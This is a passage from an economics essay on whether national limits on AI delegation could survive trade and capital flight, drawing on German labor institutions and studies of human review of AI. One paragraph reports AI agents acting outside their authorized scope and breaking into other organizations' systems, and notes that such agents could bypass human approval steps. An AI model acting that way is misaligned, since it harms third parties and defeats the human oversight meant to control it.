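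Open trade may shift still more of the cost of a labor protection onto workers. The economist Rodrik, who asked in 1997 whether globalization had left governments powerless to regulate, argued that employers in an open economy react more strongly to the price of labor. They can buy from abroad, or produce there, when labor at home becomes expensive. The claim does not hold in every model of trade. Where it does, a labor protection can survive foreign competition because workers pay for most of it themselves, a less encouraging explanation than the one about German firms and their skilled staff.

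### A model with invented numbers

A simple model puts these pieces together. It measures everything as a percentage of what the country would produce without the rule. To the forgone gain *g*, the offsetting benefit *b* and the net cost *n* = *g* − *b*, it adds three quantities:

- *a* is the part of the net cost that lower wages absorb.
- *r* = *n* − *a* is the remainder, which falls on the owners of capital.
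- *k* is the relocation cost, including the home advantages that a firm gives up by leaving.

Capital stays if *r* is at most *k*. Voters keep the rule if they value it at *n* or more. This test is strict because it counts the part of the cost that falls on capital as well as the part that comes out of wages.

The table works through three invented cases with a relocation cost of 2.

| Case | *g* | *b* | *n* | *a* | *r* | Capital (*k* = 2) |
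|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor rule | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | stays |
| Rule with no benefit | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | stays, just |
| AI rule | 20 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | leaves |

The rule with no benefit survives because wages absorb a third of its cost and the rest is no larger than the cost of moving capital abroad. The AI rule brings the same benefit as the labor rule, yet capital leaves. So an offsetting benefit is neither necessary nor sufficient for a rule to survive, though it can decide a particular case. Without its benefit, the labor rule would cost capital 3 percent, and capital would leave.

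This partly repairs the labor analogy. The second case shows how a rule can last even if employers do not profit from it, and the French laws suggest that costs of about that size are realistic. But the protection is limited. In the third case, the forgone gain would have to fall to 9.5 percent of output for capital to stay, and whether the real figure is that low depends on how much AI adds to output.

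The model treats the departure of capital as a single event, which makes it look more final than it would be. As capital leaves, workers have less equipment, so they produce less and their wages fall. Eventually capital earns nearly as much at home as it would abroad, and the outflow stops. If wages alone had to adjust in the third case, they would have to absorb 15.5 percent of output instead of 5. If wages make up 60 percent of output, that means a pay cut of about a quarter. The country would still exist, as Krugman says, and it could keep its rule if voters wanted it enough to accept that cut.

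### When the rival input is AI

Foreign workers become more expensive as they become more productive. Krugman observed in 1994 that the main result of rising productivity in Japan was higher Japanese wages, which is one reason why low-wage competitors rarely stay that way. An AI system has no wage to rise with its productivity. Its owner may charge more while computing is scarce or good rival systems are few, but competition among sellers would tend to turn the gains into lower prices.

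This makes it much harder for wages to absorb the cost of a limit. Suppose a translator charges $100 for a document that takes her four hours, and an AI system abroad produces one of the same quality for $2. To match that price, she would have to work for 50 cents an hour. She will find another job, and comparative advantage ensures that the country has something else to export. But wages in any exported task that the country reserved for people would have to fall toward the price of AI, and everyone would leave that work long before wages fell that far.

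Imports create a second difficulty. If the law reserves translation for people but lets customers buy from abroad, they will order the $2 AI version and the rule will protect little work. To prevent this, the country would need a barrier to imports of AI translations as well as the labor rule. Countries with strict dismissal rules mostly avoided this problem. They imported goods from countries without such rules, but their own factories' costs usually stayed close enough to those of foreign competitors for the factories to keep operating.

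Relocation also costs less when the work consists of information. A furniture maker needs years to move a factory, while a bank could send its loan applications to a foreign server within an afternoon. The bank would keep its branches and customers and move only the loan decisions. The cost of relocating such work may be close to zero, so even a modest cost to capital could be enough to send it abroad.

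A government can block some of this by attaching the rule to the customer instead of the workplace. It could require a person to approve every loan refusal sent to one of its residents, wherever the bank makes the decision. A surcharge on AI use that applies wherever the model runs follows the same principle. A customer-based rule would work fairly well for services that foreign firms sell into the country, if the government can check them, but it would not help exporters, whose customers live under other laws.

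### Work that has to stay

Much of the economy faces little of this pressure. A nursing home in Lyon cannot lose its residents to a cheaper one in Manila, and schools, plumbers and most other local services are similarly sheltered. Criminal courts have no foreign competitors either, so a country that requires a human judge to decide every criminal case loses no exports as a result.

Even in these sectors, some work can move abroad. A hospital has to wash its patients where they are, but it can send their scans to another country for an AI system to read. Companies that find the local courts too slow can agree to settle contract disputes by arbitration abroad. A limit on AI delegation would therefore be easiest to keep for tasks that must be done on site, or for which the state alone decides who may do the work.

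Limiting AI in sheltered work still imposes costs on the rest of the country. If courts and care homes could save a fifth of their costs through AI and the law forbids it, taxpayers and patients cover the difference, and some of them own or work for exporting firms. But the total is smaller because the rule covers less of the economy. If the AI rule in the model applies only to a sheltered tenth of the economy, a forgone gain of 20 percent there equals 2 percent of national output. Owners of capital would tolerate that loss even if the rule brought no offsetting benefit and wages absorbed none of the cost.

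The remaining pressure comes mostly from imitation. If courts in a neighboring country start to settle cases in a week that take a year at home, people will notice and ask for the same, even if their own courts are sheltered from trade.

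## What labor protections gave back in skills and cooperation

In the model with invented numbers, an offsetting benefit of 2.5 percent of output kept capital in the country with the labor rule. Real labor institutions could produce a similar benefit because employers and workers both avoid investments that the other side could later exploit. A worker will not spend years learning one firm's methods if the firm may dismiss her next month, and a firm will not train her if a competitor can hire her away. A rule that makes either outcome less likely can raise output, even though it stops the employer from doing some profitable things.

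### Skills that lose their value when the job ends

Suppose a machinist can learn a milling process that only her employer uses. The training costs her $40,000 in lost earnings and then raises her pay by $5,000 a year for as long as she stays, so she must stay eight years to break even. If she expects to stay only five years, she will do better to learn a skill that other employers also want.

In 2001, Margarita Estevez-Abe, Torben Iversen and David Soskice built a theory of the welfare state on workers' choice of which skills to learn. In their account, dismissal protection makes it safer to learn skills that only one firm needs. Unemployment benefits do the same for skills that only one industry needs, because a printer who loses his job can wait for another printing job instead of starting again as a driver. In Hall and Soskice's summary, benefits do this best when they are generous and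 closely tied to previous wages.

Hall and Gingerich (2009), in *Varieties of Capitalism and Institutional Complementarities in the Political Economy*, put average job tenure in the first half of the 1990s at 9.9 years in coordinated economies and 7.3 in liberal ones. The longer tenure fits the theory, but we would see the same difference if dismissal law merely kept people in jobs that suited them badly.

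### Why a firm would train its competitors' future staff

An apprentice welder learns skills that many firms can use. The standard theory, which Gary Becker set out in the 1960s, predicts that employers will not pay for such training. In a fully competitive labor market, rivals bid the welder's wage up to the value of what she produces, so the firm that trained her gets nothing back.

Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke showed in the late 1990s that this prediction can fail when wages are compressed, meaning that pay rises less with skill than output does. Suppose an untrained worker produces $30 an hour and a trained one $40. Changing jobs takes time and effort, so employers can pay each worker $4 less than they produce, or $26 and $36. The firm earns $4 an hour either way, so it has no reason to pay for training. If a sector agreement instead sets the wages at $27 and $33, the firm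 earns $3 an hour on the untrained worker and $7 on the trained one, so training brings in an extra $4 an hour.

If a worker with skill *s* produces *f*(*s*) and earns *w*(*s*), the firm's profit on her is *f*(*s*) − *w*(*s*). More training can be profitable for the firm only where *f* rises faster than *w*.

Wage compression also gives workers less reason to train, since the reward for skill in the example falls from $10 an hour to $6. It therefore increases training only if employers could afford to pay for it and workers could not, which is plausible when the trainees are sixteen and cannot borrow.

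A rival could still offer the trained welder $34 and profit, so the arrangement depends on most employers keeping to the agreed rates. Hall and Soskice credit German employers' associations with much of this discipline. The associations press large firms to take on apprentices and watch for firms that rely on other firms' training. They also negotiate industry-wide skill categories, so an apprentice whose firm doesn't keep her can find work elsewhere.

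### What a works council can add

When a manager says the firm will fail without a pay freeze, the staff cannot tell whether the manager is bluffing, so they may refuse a freeze that would have saved their jobs. Richard Freeman and Edward Lazear argued in 1995 that a works council with access to the firm's accounts can find out whether the claim is true. Workers also often know how to save labor but keep quiet if speaking up is likely to get them laid off. A council with a say over layoffs makes it safer for them to speak. Hall and Soskice add that in Germany either side can take a disputed decision to the union and the employers' association, which makes the council's promises more believable.

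Freeman and Lazear also explained why firms rarely set up strong councils voluntarily. A council may increase the total that the firm and its workers divide, but it also gives workers a larger share. Suppose a council raises the total from 100 to 110 and the workers' share from 20 to 30 percent. Workers now get 33 instead of 20, but profit falls from 80 to 77, so the employer will oppose the council even though the total has grown.

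A rule that benefits the country may therefore not benefit the owners of capital. Voters then have a reason to keep the rule, but the firm has no reason to stay, which qualifies Hall and Soskice's picture of employers defending the institutions that help them. Sector bargaining reduces this conflict. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022), in *The German Model of Industrial Relations*, note that negotiating pay at the industry level keeps much of the dispute over money out of individual firms. A works council that doesn't negotiate basic wages is less threatening to an employer who shows it the accounts.

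In 1997, Wolfgang Streeck argued that constraints can improve a firm precisely because it would never choose them. A toolmaker that can't cut wages or dismiss people quickly can't compete on price, so it has to make products customers will pay more for, which requires better training and equipment.

Some firms surely responded like this, but the effect is easy to exaggerate. Suppose two toolmakers of equal size produce $20 and $40 per hour of work. A wage floor of $25 closes the first and raises the industry's average productivity from $30 to $40, even though neither firm has become more productive. The country gains only if the workers who lost their jobs find work that is at least as productive.

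### From institutions to what a country exports

Hall and Soskice combine these mechanisms into a theory of trade called comparative institutional advantage. They argue that a country's institutions make its firms relatively better at some activities than at others, so open trade leads the country to specialize in the activities its firms do relatively well. If they are right, trade can strengthen the industries that depend on a labor institution instead of weakening the institution.

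Hall and Soskice's main example is innovation. They expect coordinated economies to be better at incremental innovation and liberal economies to be better at radical innovation. Incremental innovation is a stream of small improvements to existing products and processes, which is how machine tools and engines tend to get better. It depends on workers skilled enough to see what could change and secure enough to suggest it, even when the change affects their own jobs. Radical innovation means entirely new products or major changes in how firms make them, and it matters more in fields such as biotechnology and software. A firm attempting it wants to hire specialists quickly and release them if the project fails.

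They tested this with European patents in thirty fields of technology. For each field, they subtracted its share of the world's patents from its share of a country's patents. If machine tools made up 5 percent of German patents and 3 percent of all patents, Germany's score would be plus 2 points. Germany specialized in fields such as machine tools, mechanical engineering and transport, while the United States specialized in medical engineering, biotechnology, semiconductors and telecommunications. The two countries' patterns of specialization were nearly opposite in both 1983–84 and 1993–94.

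A comparison of two countries is weak evidence for a theory about two kinds of economy. In 2004, the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor tested the theory on many more countries, using patents and scientific publications and how often later work cited them. He found that the predicted pattern depended heavily on including the United States among the liberal economies. The United States also differs from Germany in its size, universities and military research spending, any of which could explain a lead in semiconductors. Taylor's result damages the general claim about radical and incremental innovation, but it leaves open the narrower question that matters more here, which is whether German toolmakers benefit from secure and well-trained staff.

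Specialization also doesn't show that a country is better off, but Hall and Soskice report national averages for income and growth. From 1985 to 1997, income per head averaged $17,902 in eleven coordinated economies and $16,890 in six liberal ones, although the United States had the highest, at $22,862. From 1985 to 1998, the liberal economies grew by an average of 3.2 percent a year and the coordinated ones by 2.3 percent. Without Ireland, the liberal average falls to 2.5 percent. These countries differ in too many other ways for the figures to measure the effect of labor institutions, but they make it hard to argue that coordination was ruinous.

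### The same labor rule in two financial systems

A promise of long-term employment is worth little if shareholders can force the firm to cut staff after one bad quarter. Investors who will accept temporarily low profits make the promise more believable. Two institutions are complementary when each raises the return to the other. Hall and Gingerich tested whether this is true of labor relations and corporate governance (roughly, how firms raise money and answer to investors).

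They scored twenty OECD countries on each from 0, for coordination through markets, to 1, for coordination through associations and long-term ties. They then estimated how combinations of the two scores related to annual growth in income per head from 1971 to 1997. Holding other factors at their averages, their model predicts these growth rates:

| | Market-based corporate governance (0) | Coordinated corporate governance (1) |
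|---|---|---|
| Market-based labor relations (0) | 2.99% | 0.61% |
| Coordinated labor relations (1) | 1.21% | 2.83% |

The growth rates of the two matched combinations differ by only 0.16 points, much less than the uncertainty in the estimates. Coordinated labor relations appear to reduce growth very little when investors are patient, but by 1.78 points a year when they are not. If this is even roughly right, no single figure can describe the offsetting benefit of a works council or a dismissal law. A country that copied German labor law but kept American-style stock markets might take on most of the law's drawbacks and get little benefit in return.

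Effects this large are hard to believe. A country growing at 0.61 percent a year for 27 years would end up about half as rich as one that started level with it and grew at 2.99 percent. Countries tend to have matching institutions, so the data probably contain few cases close to the most extreme mismatches, and the model's estimates for those mismatches are extrapolations.

The scores also stay fixed for the whole period, so Hall and Gingerich could not use the usual method of removing lasting differences between countries. Some other permanent feature of these countries could therefore explain the result. Hall and Gingerich reran the estimates leaving out various doubtful cases, such as Japan and Switzerland. The interaction between the two scores remained positive in all 32 versions but was not statistically significant in three. The direction of the result is fairly credible, but the growth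 rates in the table should be treated as illustrations.

### The German board reform of August 1994

To isolate the effect of a single rule, researchers need to compare similar firms that differ only in whether the rule applies to them, rather than compare countries. A German reform happened to create such firms.

Before August 1994, every German stock corporation had to give employees one third of the seats on its supervisory board, which appoints the top managers, sets their pay and takes part in decisions on large investments. A reform that month removed this duty for newly incorporated firms with fewer than 500 employees, while those already incorporated had to keep their employee directors permanently. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compared the two groups, using firms incorporated up to two years before or after the cutoff, according to NBER's *Worker Representation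 on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020).

Firms founded in 1993 and 1995 could differ for other reasons, such as the state of the economy when they started. The researchers therefore made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect, and subtracted any difference they found there. They saw no sign that founders had timed incorporation around the cutoff. They also repeated the analysis as if the reform had happened four or eight years later, to check that the method didn't produce effects when there was no reform.

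A well-known theory predicts that employee directors reduce investment. Say a machine costs $100 and brings in $130. Once the firm has bought it, the $100 is gone, and workers can bargain over the whole $130. If they can claim a share *φ* of the revenue *R*, the firm will buy the machine at cost *C* only when

(1 − *φ*)*R* ≥ *C*

With these numbers, the firm refuses to invest if workers can claim more than about 23 percent. Economists call this the hold-up problem. If employee directors strengthen the workers' claim, firms with them should own less equipment.

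In the 2019 version of their study, Jäger and colleagues found that firms with employee directors had 40 to 50 percent more fixed capital. Value added per employee was 16 to 21 percent higher, and the firms did more of their production in-house. Median wages were 2.0 to 3.4 percent higher, but the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers found no clear effect on profitability and no effect on how many firms closed. The share of board members with aristocratic titles fell by 60 percent.

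Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) were more cautious in the journal version. They reported no effect on wages or on labor's share of income, and wrote that employee seats "if anything" increased capital formation. It is safest to conclude that the seats did not deter investment. The large increase in capital is less certain.

Even the large increase would not be free. Output per employee rose, but the study found no effect on total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor and capital combined. As far as the estimates show, workers produced more because they had more equipment, which the firm had to pay for.

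The machine example also suggests why employee directors might favor investment. If workers can claim half the revenue, they gain $65 from a machine that leaves the owners $35 worse off. Workers with a say in the decision will want to buy it, and the two sides together gain $30. But the same workers would also want a $100 machine that brings in only $90, because they would still gain $45. Jäger and colleagues acknowledge that their result could reflect wasteful investment of this kind. They could not measure the full effect on shareholders, partly because their dividend data were incomplete.

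The reform also tested a mild form of codetermination, since shareholders kept two thirds of the seats and could always outvote the employees. Only about 12 percent of the stock corporations in the sample were publicly listed, so the findings are more relevant to mid-sized private companies than to Volkswagen. German law also allowed works councils in both groups of firms, so the study could only measure what board seats added to that system. In a research brief, Jäger and colleagues report that board seats had no larger effect on wages in industries where works councils were common. This counts slightly against the idea that German labor institutions strongly reinforce one another.

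Later work suggests that codetermination has smaller effects, good or bad, than it had seemed to. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) reviewed studies of firms and workers and found zero or small positive effects, though the evidence does not rule out moderate gains in productivity, wages and job stability. It also examined countries after codetermination reforms between the 1960s and the 2010s, and detected no effect on the economy as a whole or on the quality of industrial relations.

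Jäger and colleagues offer three explanations for this: codetermination laws give workers little authority, countries that pass them tend to have much informal consultation already, and the effects may depend on other institutions, such as unions and collective bargaining. The first explanation weakens the case for using codetermination as a model, because it means the rule may have done little harm mainly because it constrained firms so little. NBER's *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* calls codetermination "a moderate institution" and lists its effects on innovation among the open questions.

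### Dismissal protection and productivity

Codetermination gives workers a say but usually leaves the final decision to the employer. Dismissal law can block the employer's decision, and the evidence on its effects is less favorable.

From the 1970s on, many American state courts recognized exceptions to employers' freedom to dismiss people without a reason, for example when an employer acted in bad faith or broke an implied promise of job security. Because states adopted these exceptions at different times, David Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler could compare businesses in states with and without them. In their 2007 study, the protections reduced hiring and firing, and fewer new firms opened. Factories used more capital per worker, but their total factor productivity fell.

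The increase in capital resembles the German result, but the two may have different causes. If dismissing people becomes expensive, a factory may buy machines to avoid hiring them. Jäger and colleagues rejected this explanation for the German result because employment in firms with employee directors was, if anything, slightly higher. Autor and colleagues found that employment grew strongly after courts adopted the protections, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that makes workers more expensive. They called their findings suggestive but tentative.

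These court rulings were also very mild by European standards, and they took effect in an economy with little else to support long-term employment. On Hall and Gingerich's argument, job protection should bring the smallest benefit in such an economy. So the American result is fairly good evidence that dismissal protection can reduce efficiency, but weaker evidence that it did so in Germany or Sweden.

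Andrea Bassanini, Luca Nunziata and Danielle Venn's 2009 study of industries in OECD countries from 1982 to 2003 is closer to the European case. Strict dismissal rules should matter most in industries that often need to lay people off. They found that productivity growth in those industries, relative to other industries, was slower in countries with stricter rules. Rules on temporary contracts had no such effect, which suggests that governments could not undo the damage by loosening those rules while leaving protections for permanent jobs unchanged.

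Because their method compares industries with one another, it misses any benefit that reaches all of them equally, such as calmer labor relations or workers who accept new technology more readily because they feel secure. But if job security made people learn more, the industries where workers most fear dismissal would probably gain more than others, and in these data any such gain was too small to outweigh the losses.

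A lower growth rate also does more damage than a one-time loss. If a dismissal law reduced national growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, an invented but moderate figure, output would be about 3 percent lower after thirty years, a loss so gradual that the country might never notice it.

### Which protections paid for themselves

Sector bargaining combined with apprenticeships has the strongest case for a real offsetting benefit. Each step of the mechanism is plausible, and countries that relied on this combination stayed rich. But the evidence is indirect, and no study described here isolates the effect as cleanly as the 1994 reform allows for board seats.

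Much of the benefit of Germany's industry agreements is collective, so the firms that left them did not prove that the benefit was imaginary. Each firm gains when its competitors train apprentices and keep to the agreed wages, but it gains still more by staying out and hiring the people others have trained. This incentive to leave helps explain why bargaining coverage held up better in countries where individual firms could not opt out.

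Board seats for employees were close to neutral, and works councils may have been too, although the evidence on them is weaker. Jäger and colleagues cite a 2007 comparison by Addison and others in which establishments with works councils did not invest less than those without, but firms with councils could differ from the others in ways the comparison missed.

Dismissal protection probably did more economic harm than good in many places, yet it survived. The French laws that apply to firms with 50 or more employees are a clearer example. Hall and Soskice concede in a footnote that some non-market institutions merely generate rents (extra income that people receive because a rule shields them from competition) or make the economy less efficient. Protected employees might defend a dismissal law to keep such rents, whether or not the law makes anyone more productive.

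These cases support the tentative conclusion from the model that a rule can last for decades even if its benefits don't offset the losses it causes. A limit on AI delegation might do the same.

The net costs that countries tolerated were small, however. None of these studies found a labor rule that cost a rich country close to 10 percent of its output, and a cost of 2 or 3 percent is easy to overlook among the other reasons one country is richer than another. The record of dismissal law would be a fair precedent for a limit on AI delegation that cost that little, but none of the protections discussed here would be a precedent for one that cost 15 or 20 percent, whether or not they paid for themselves.

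## Whether limits on AI delegation give anything back

Apprenticeships under sector bargaining gave German firms skilled staff, which probably offset part of the rules' cost. A limit on AI delegation may bring no comparable benefit. If an AI system does a task better, faster and more cheaply than a person, a law that puts the person back into the process only adds delay and mistakes.

Suppose a bank's AI system refuses 2,000 loan applications a day and an officer must approve every refusal. Spending ten minutes on each file would take about 42 officers working eight-hour days, which is expensive. At thirty seconds per file, the bank would need only two or three officers, but they couldn't read much of each file, so their review would protect almost no one.

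The argument is strong if the person adds nothing. Researchers have tested this in hundreds of experiments, and the results depend heavily on the task.

### When a human reviewer improves the result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is close to how an approval rule works.

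The researchers compared such different experiments using Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. By this measure, people working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain. But they did worse, by 0.23, than the better of the two, human or AI, working alone.

The result depended mostly on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both, scoring 0.46 higher than the people alone. Where the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone. One set of experiments in the pool used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was 73 percent accurate on each. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI's help, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. People classified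 bird photos with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same team's follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier pool. People and AI working together showed a gain of 0.53 over people alone, but a loss of 0.35 against whichever of the two did better alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The loss figure also comes from a fairly small group of 171 comparisons that included the AI working alone. Still, better AI has evidently not eliminated the loss.

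Results vary across medical trials. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, by contrast, students with a language model did better than both the model alone and the students who worked without one.

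Specialists can also catch serious mistakes. In the trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists found invented details that mattered clinically in 6.5 percent of the AI's responses. They usually noticed such details when they worked with the system, and the combination led to fewer errors overall. The trial did not test the system alone, so it does not show how much a hospital would lose by removing the cardiologist.

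The least encouraging result comes from lie detection. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a model classified 90 percent of statements correctly, but people who saw its verdicts got only 76 percent right, so they would have done better by copying all its answers.

People too often ignore good advice and are poor at recognizing bad advice, according to *Beyond AI advice* (2026). *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence. AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the items the model had answered correctly, but brought no clear gain on those it had answered wrongly. These findings are a weak basis for an approval rule, which depends on reviewers doing well when the AI is wrong.

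### How the benefit of review shrinks

A little arithmetic shows what happens when the AI improves and the reviewer doesn't. Let *e* be the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 refusals by the bank's system are wrong. An officer who corrects 40 percent of the errors and overturns 2 percent of the justified refusals fixes 40 decisions and introduces 18 new errors, so review leaves 22 fewer errors. If the system improves until only 30 refusals in 1,000 are wrong, the same officer fixes 12 and introduces about 19. With these invented rates, review adds more errors than it removes once the system's error rate falls below about 5 percent.

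The officer may also become less attentive as errors become rarer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. This effect is called "falling asleep at the wheel". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a heavy workload also encourages rubber-stamping.

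A bank will keep its reviewers without a law as long as review saves it more than it costs. A law requiring review therefore changes the bank's behavior mainly where review costs more than it saves, which tends to be where reviewers catch the fewest mistakes. This is a serious objection to approval rules, but it assumes that the bank bears the losses from its mistakes. A bank that wrongly refuses a good applicant loses a little interest, while the applicant may lose a house. If a wrongful refusal does ten times as much harm as an unwise loan, the officer who corrects 12 decisions and spoils 19 still prevents far more harm than she causes, though her salary must be subtracted from that benefit.

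Accidents are a similar reason for human review, because a single one can outweigh years of saved time. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had acted outside their authorized scope, in some cases by breaking into other organizations' systems. An AI company has good reasons to prevent this, but it doesn't bear all the losses of the organizations its agents break into. Human approval would help only if the agent can't act without it, and an agent that gets around its permissions may also get around the approval step.

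Better procedures can make review faster and more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who check whether a court should rule against a defendant who never responded to a claim. Across 204 cases, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and most checks took 24 to 34 percent less time. *Beyond AI advice* proposes that the person and the AI judge each case separately and that a tiebreaker settle their disagreements. This worked better than the usual practice of showing people the AI's advice, with or without an explanation, except where people did no better than chance.

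Dividing the work may also help. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments could explain this. A bank can adopt any of these procedures without a law, but a law could require them for applicants whose losses the bank would otherwise ignore, for example by making officers record their own view before they see the system's output.

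### Skills that fade

People who stop doing a task may lose the ability to do it, and a limit on delegation could keep them in practice. The best-known evidence concerns endoscopists, who search the colon for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer). In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centers that had begun routinely using AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI, comparing the three months before its introduction with the three months after.

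Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these procedures (226 of 795) before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent (145 of 648) afterwards. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the 95 percent confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points, and exposure to AI remained associated with lower detection after adjustment for other factors. The Hospitalist reports that each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

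The study compared two short periods without random assignment, so a different mix of patients could also explain the fall. The Hospitalist also reports that detection fell more in centers that had started with higher rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable, but it is weak evidence about skill because unusually high rates tend to drop back toward the average anyway.

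A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they used the AI, while they used it, and after its removal. They counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more. The figures were:

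| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using the AI was statistically significant. A rough calculation from the counts, treating every procedure as independent, suggests that the experienced doctors' rate is unlikely to have fallen by more than about 5 points. The two studies could both be right, because the Polish doctors may have lost some of their ability to spot small adenomas, which the Norwegian measure leaves out. The experienced Norwegian doctors also showed no significant gain from the AI, so they may have relied on it less. Loss of skill after a few months of AI use is therefore a reasonable worry, but a single uncontrolled study is not enough to establish it.

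If the Polish result is right, approval rules may not preserve skill, even though a person makes the final decision. The doctors remained in charge of every procedure and decided what to do about each spot the AI marked, but their unassisted performance fell. Preserving the skill would require regular work without the AI. A hospital could arrange this for some of its procedures and lose much less of the AI's benefit than it would by banning AI from all of them.

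A hospital has some reason to limit AI delegation voluntarily, since its AI system could fail on a busy day. It has less reason to care whether its doctors could still work unaided at their next job. The benefit of keeping that ability also shrinks if AI becomes reliable and available everywhere, just as few employers now mind that their accountants have become slower at long division.

### Training posts for juniors

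New loan officers learn on easy loan applications, and a bank will probably hand those to AI first. If it then stops hiring beginners, it saves money immediately but runs short of experienced officers ten years later. Kulveit and colleagues expect the problem to start earlier, because firms and workers have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect AI to replace it.

Individual banks are unlikely to solve this problem because each would prefer to hire officers that another bank has trained. Like the apprentice welder's skills, an officer's skills are useful to many employers. A law that required people to handle some files would keep training posts open at every bank, and no domestic competitor could save money by closing them.

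Letting beginners work with AI may not be a substitute for practice without it. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they used AI, but after it was removed, their detection rate was not significantly different from their starting rate. The rheumatology trial showed that students diagnose better when they use a language model, but it did not show that they learned to diagnose.

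However, reserving a task for people is an expensive way to pay for training. The bank could let AI process every application and have juniors practice on old files, while a levy on all banks covers the juniors' wages. They may learn less from old files than from real responsibility, but the forgone gain would be much smaller. Either policy is worthwhile only if the country will still need senior loan officers once the juniors are ready, and nobody knows whether it will. If the country stops training juniors while it waits to find out, it cannot produce experienced officers within a year.

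### Customers and insurers

Some customers may pay more for a human decision. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* mentions research in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI. If borrowers also trust people more, a bank can advertise that people make its loan decisions and charge more for its loans. The bank doesn't need a law to do this, and a law requiring every bank to use human decision-makers would take away its selling point.

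A law might help where customers can't check a company's claim that a person does the work. Any bank can say that an officer reads each loan file, but a borrower can't tell whether the officer spent ten minutes or thirty seconds on his. An inspected standard would solve that problem, but it could be voluntary, like an organic label on food.

Even without a law, insurers can also require human approval in their policies or charge clients less for having it. They would struggle most with a mistake that thousands of clients make on the same day because they share an AI system. A rule that slowed such decisions might make the risk easier to insure. This is speculative, and an insurer could get a similar effect by capping how much it pays for any one failure.

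Both benefits would probably shrink as AI systems build up a good record. Customers may come to distrust the human instead, just as most people would already distrust a bank that added up their accounts by hand.

### What employees bring to a negotiation

A bargaining rule can produce a different kind of benefit, because employers often need their staff's help to make a new system work, and staff who fear for their jobs have little reason to help.

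Deutsche Telekom's agreements address that fear. As Equitable Growth describes them, a 2010 agreement requires the company to use automation first to reduce subcontracting, which gives its own staff some security. Managers must consult the works council before they buy new technology, and the two sides then decide whether to rule a tool out or negotiate its use. Call-center workers could choose whether to use an AI assistant that looks up answers. Most used it and helped correct its mistakes.

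Managers reported higher service quality scores and fewer repeat calls from customers. Works councils were also less likely to oppose an expensive system after the company had already paid for it. The account is plausible, but it covers one company, has no comparison group and relies on what managers said. One of its two authors is research director of an American telecommunications union.

In a summary of his 2022 article *Conflict or Cooperation?*, Van Overbeke compares the adoption of industrial robots in 25 OECD economies. Those with stronger cooperative institutions, such as works councils and sector organizations, installed more robots, even after he accounted for other differences between them. British industry, for example, adopted robots at about half the rate of German, Swedish and Danish industry. He argues that these institutions let employers make believable promises about who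 will gain and who will lose. Workers who know they will keep their jobs and share in higher productivity are more willing to retrain and to suggest what else the firm could automate.

Presidente (2022), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, found a similar pattern across advanced and developing economies, but he explains it by conflict. His model is a version of the hold-up problem in which the firm loses part of its investment if the workers walk out. The wage is

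*w* = *β* × [*R* − *K* × (1 − *σ*)]

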